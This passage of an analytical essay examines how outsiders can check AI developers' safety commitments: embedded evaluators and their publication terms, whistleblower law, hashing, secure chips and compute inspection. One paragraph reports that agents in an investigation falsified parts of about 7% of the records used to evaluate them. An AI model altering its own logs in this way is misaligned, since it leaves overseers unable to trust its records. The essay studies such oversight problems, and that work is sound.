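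OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation covered, and excluded earlier incidents during training, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. Almost all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. Its report is therefore of little help in judging California's allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks.

OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It allowed them only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, but that is better than guessing what was removed.

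In a footnote, METR admitted that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. METR received no fee, only free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, but an evaluator that does not need a developer's money may still depend on the developer for future access.

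### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and talk to the people who make decisions about it, and they may find problems that nobody thought to include in an audit.

Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", but as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

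Anthropic then agreed to more open terms with METR, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Arrangement | Staff, time or task | Main limits on access | Publication |
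|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews one chapter of a risk report | A narrow task with limited information | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview | Two reports, subject to redactions. Apollo can explain how these affect its conclusions. |
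| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, on narrower terms than it had proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering its assessors access to source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it, which is far more than outsiders usually get.

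It still falls well short of the access employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that none of the four can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

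A more basic limitation, which Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may discover a lot about OpenAI's models and the quality of its tests. But outsiders will learn little about whether the company held a required safety review, or monitored the systems it said it would, unless the assessors come across the answer by chance.

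OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that the company skipped a test, which would not help an attacker. A fixed deadline for publication would stop a developer from delaying such a finding until after a release.

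Even with employee-level access, evaluators may not see everything. Suppose three of 2,000 internal documents would reveal a broken promise, and evaluators have time to read a random 5% of the total. Their chance of finding at least one is only about 14%. They could do much better by asking employees where to look, so restrictions on conversations can matter as much as restrictions on files.

### Whistleblowers

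Employees can report things an auditor may never learn, such as what executives said in a meeting or whether managers discouraged someone from running a test. The reports about OpenAI's missing computing power came from such insiders.

An employee who speaks up can lose a job, friends and valuable shares, which makes outsiders less likely to learn of a broken promise. Suppose 20 people know about one and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1%, that falls to 18%. The developer in the running example keeps its promise only if p is at least 40%, so frightening its staff this much would make breaking the promise profitable.

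In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders have too little evidence to decide who is right, since a company can have good reasons to enforce its security rules. But Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones. If he is right about their fear, the dismissals could reduce reporting whatever the reason for them.

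Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for handling the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. To be protected, they must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The act does not protect employees who talk to journalists or outside evaluators, and employees in other jobs have to rely on more general laws.

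Under one of those laws, people who report securities fraud to the US Securities and Exchange Commission can receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1m. On a penalty of $100m, the reward would be at least $10m, more than the $2.2m an average Anthropic employee would lose if the company's shares fell by 5%. Awards can take years, though, and most tips earn nothing. The programme also applies only to violations of securities law, so it would cover a false statement to investors but not a promise the company had merely abandoned.

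Whistleblowers may also be mistaken or hold a grudge, and they often know only part of what happened. Their reports are most useful when someone can check them against documents. Developers could let employees speak to embedded evaluators without asking permission first, and let the evaluators look for records that would confirm or refute what they hear.

### Technical proof

Outsiders could rely less on anyone's word if machines produced evidence that developers would find hard to fake. One simple way to do this already exists. A developer can run a document through a hash function, which turns it into a short string that changes if even one letter of the document does. The developer publishes the string now and the document later, and anyone can check that they match. A developer could do this with the pass marks for a safety test, but it would also have to state how many sets of pass marks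 it had recorded. Otherwise it could prepare five and reveal the most convenient one.

Brundage and colleagues recommended work on secure hardware for AI. A secure chip has a protected area that can sign a statement about the software it is running, using a secret key that the chip's owner should not be able to extract. An evaluator could use the statement to confirm that customers were using the same model it had tested. The method fails if someone finds a flaw in the chip, and it doesn't cover models running on other machines. It also cannot show whether the evaluator's tests were adequate.

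They also recommended detailed measurement of computing use. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would keep 100,000 chips busy for about 29 days. An inspector with access to the data centre's power meters and chip records would almost certainly notice.

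Records of this kind could have helped outsiders check OpenAI's 11-day pause in training, or its promise of 20% of its computing power for safety research. Inspectors would need to know more than total use, because a chip can look equally busy whether it is training a model or answering customers. They could examine what a random sample of chips was doing. If 1% of all the chips were running a forbidden training job, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would work only if the developer could not move the job before the inspectors arrived or run it on rented chips elsewhere. Small jobs would also be much easier to hide, and looking for forbidden jobs would not reveal a skipped safety test, because skipping a test uses no computing power.

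AI systems may alter the software records used to check them, a weakness that Brundage and colleagues could hardly have tested in 2020. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. METR has since urged companies to treat their recording tools as critical to security. An auditor who relies on logs would therefore need copies that neither the developer's staff nor its models can edit.

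### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers argue that outside evaluators could expose trade secrets. The objection is reasonable, because details of how a model was trained may be both relevant to its risks and valuable to rivals. But it supports redacting those details more than hiding the conclusion. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the full text and assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. Readers could then learn that an outsider had seen the redacted passages, even though they couldn't read those passages themselves.

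Evaluators have also worked with several competitors at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Developers have discussed barring evaluators from working at another company while they are embedded at one. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would make companies harder to compare and exhaust the small supply of qualified people sooner.

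Security is a stronger objection, because every additional person with access to a model is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the danger by working on the developer's premises with its equipment, as METR does at Anthropic. Developers have also considered having their own staff watch evaluators, but employees would probably speak less freely with a colleague in the room.

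The cost is small compared with what a large developer has at stake. In an earlier example, a developer was $1bn better off when it was believed and kept its promise. Spending $71m, the whole amount METR raised, would take only about 7% of that gain. A start-up could find the cost much harder to bear, which is another reason to base contributions to a common pool on revenue.

Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He works for a company that sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but his comparison with banks is fair. Six people could still check a few important promises thoroughly if they did not also have to study everything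 else.

### Present conduct and future decisions

An evaluator can confirm that a developer ran a test last week or is keeping a model from the public today, but not what the developer will do next year, because no record of that decision exists yet. A developer could pass every inspection honestly and still break its promise later, when it has more to gain from doing so.

Evaluators can look for arrangements that would make a promise easier or harder to keep. If a developer has promised to delay a dangerous model, evaluators could check whether it has enough cash to survive the delay, or has signed contracts that require it to deliver the model by a set date. A developer that could not afford to keep its promise would be unlikely to do so even if it were sincere, though these checks would not reveal what its leaders will choose.

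Verification affects a future decision more directly if evaluators will still be present when the developer makes it. Executives who expect the evaluators to notice a breach face a higher p. But the developer's promise of access is also voluntary, and the arrangements at OpenAI are short. Apollo's lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks, with a possible second assessment in early 2027. A developer that planned to break a promise could wait until its evaluators had left.

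Developers could promise 90 days' notice before they end or reduce an evaluator's access. Evaluators could also publish a short monthly statement confirming that their access had not changed. If a statement failed to appear, customers and regulators would not know that the developer had broken a promise, but they would have reason to ask questions before its next release.
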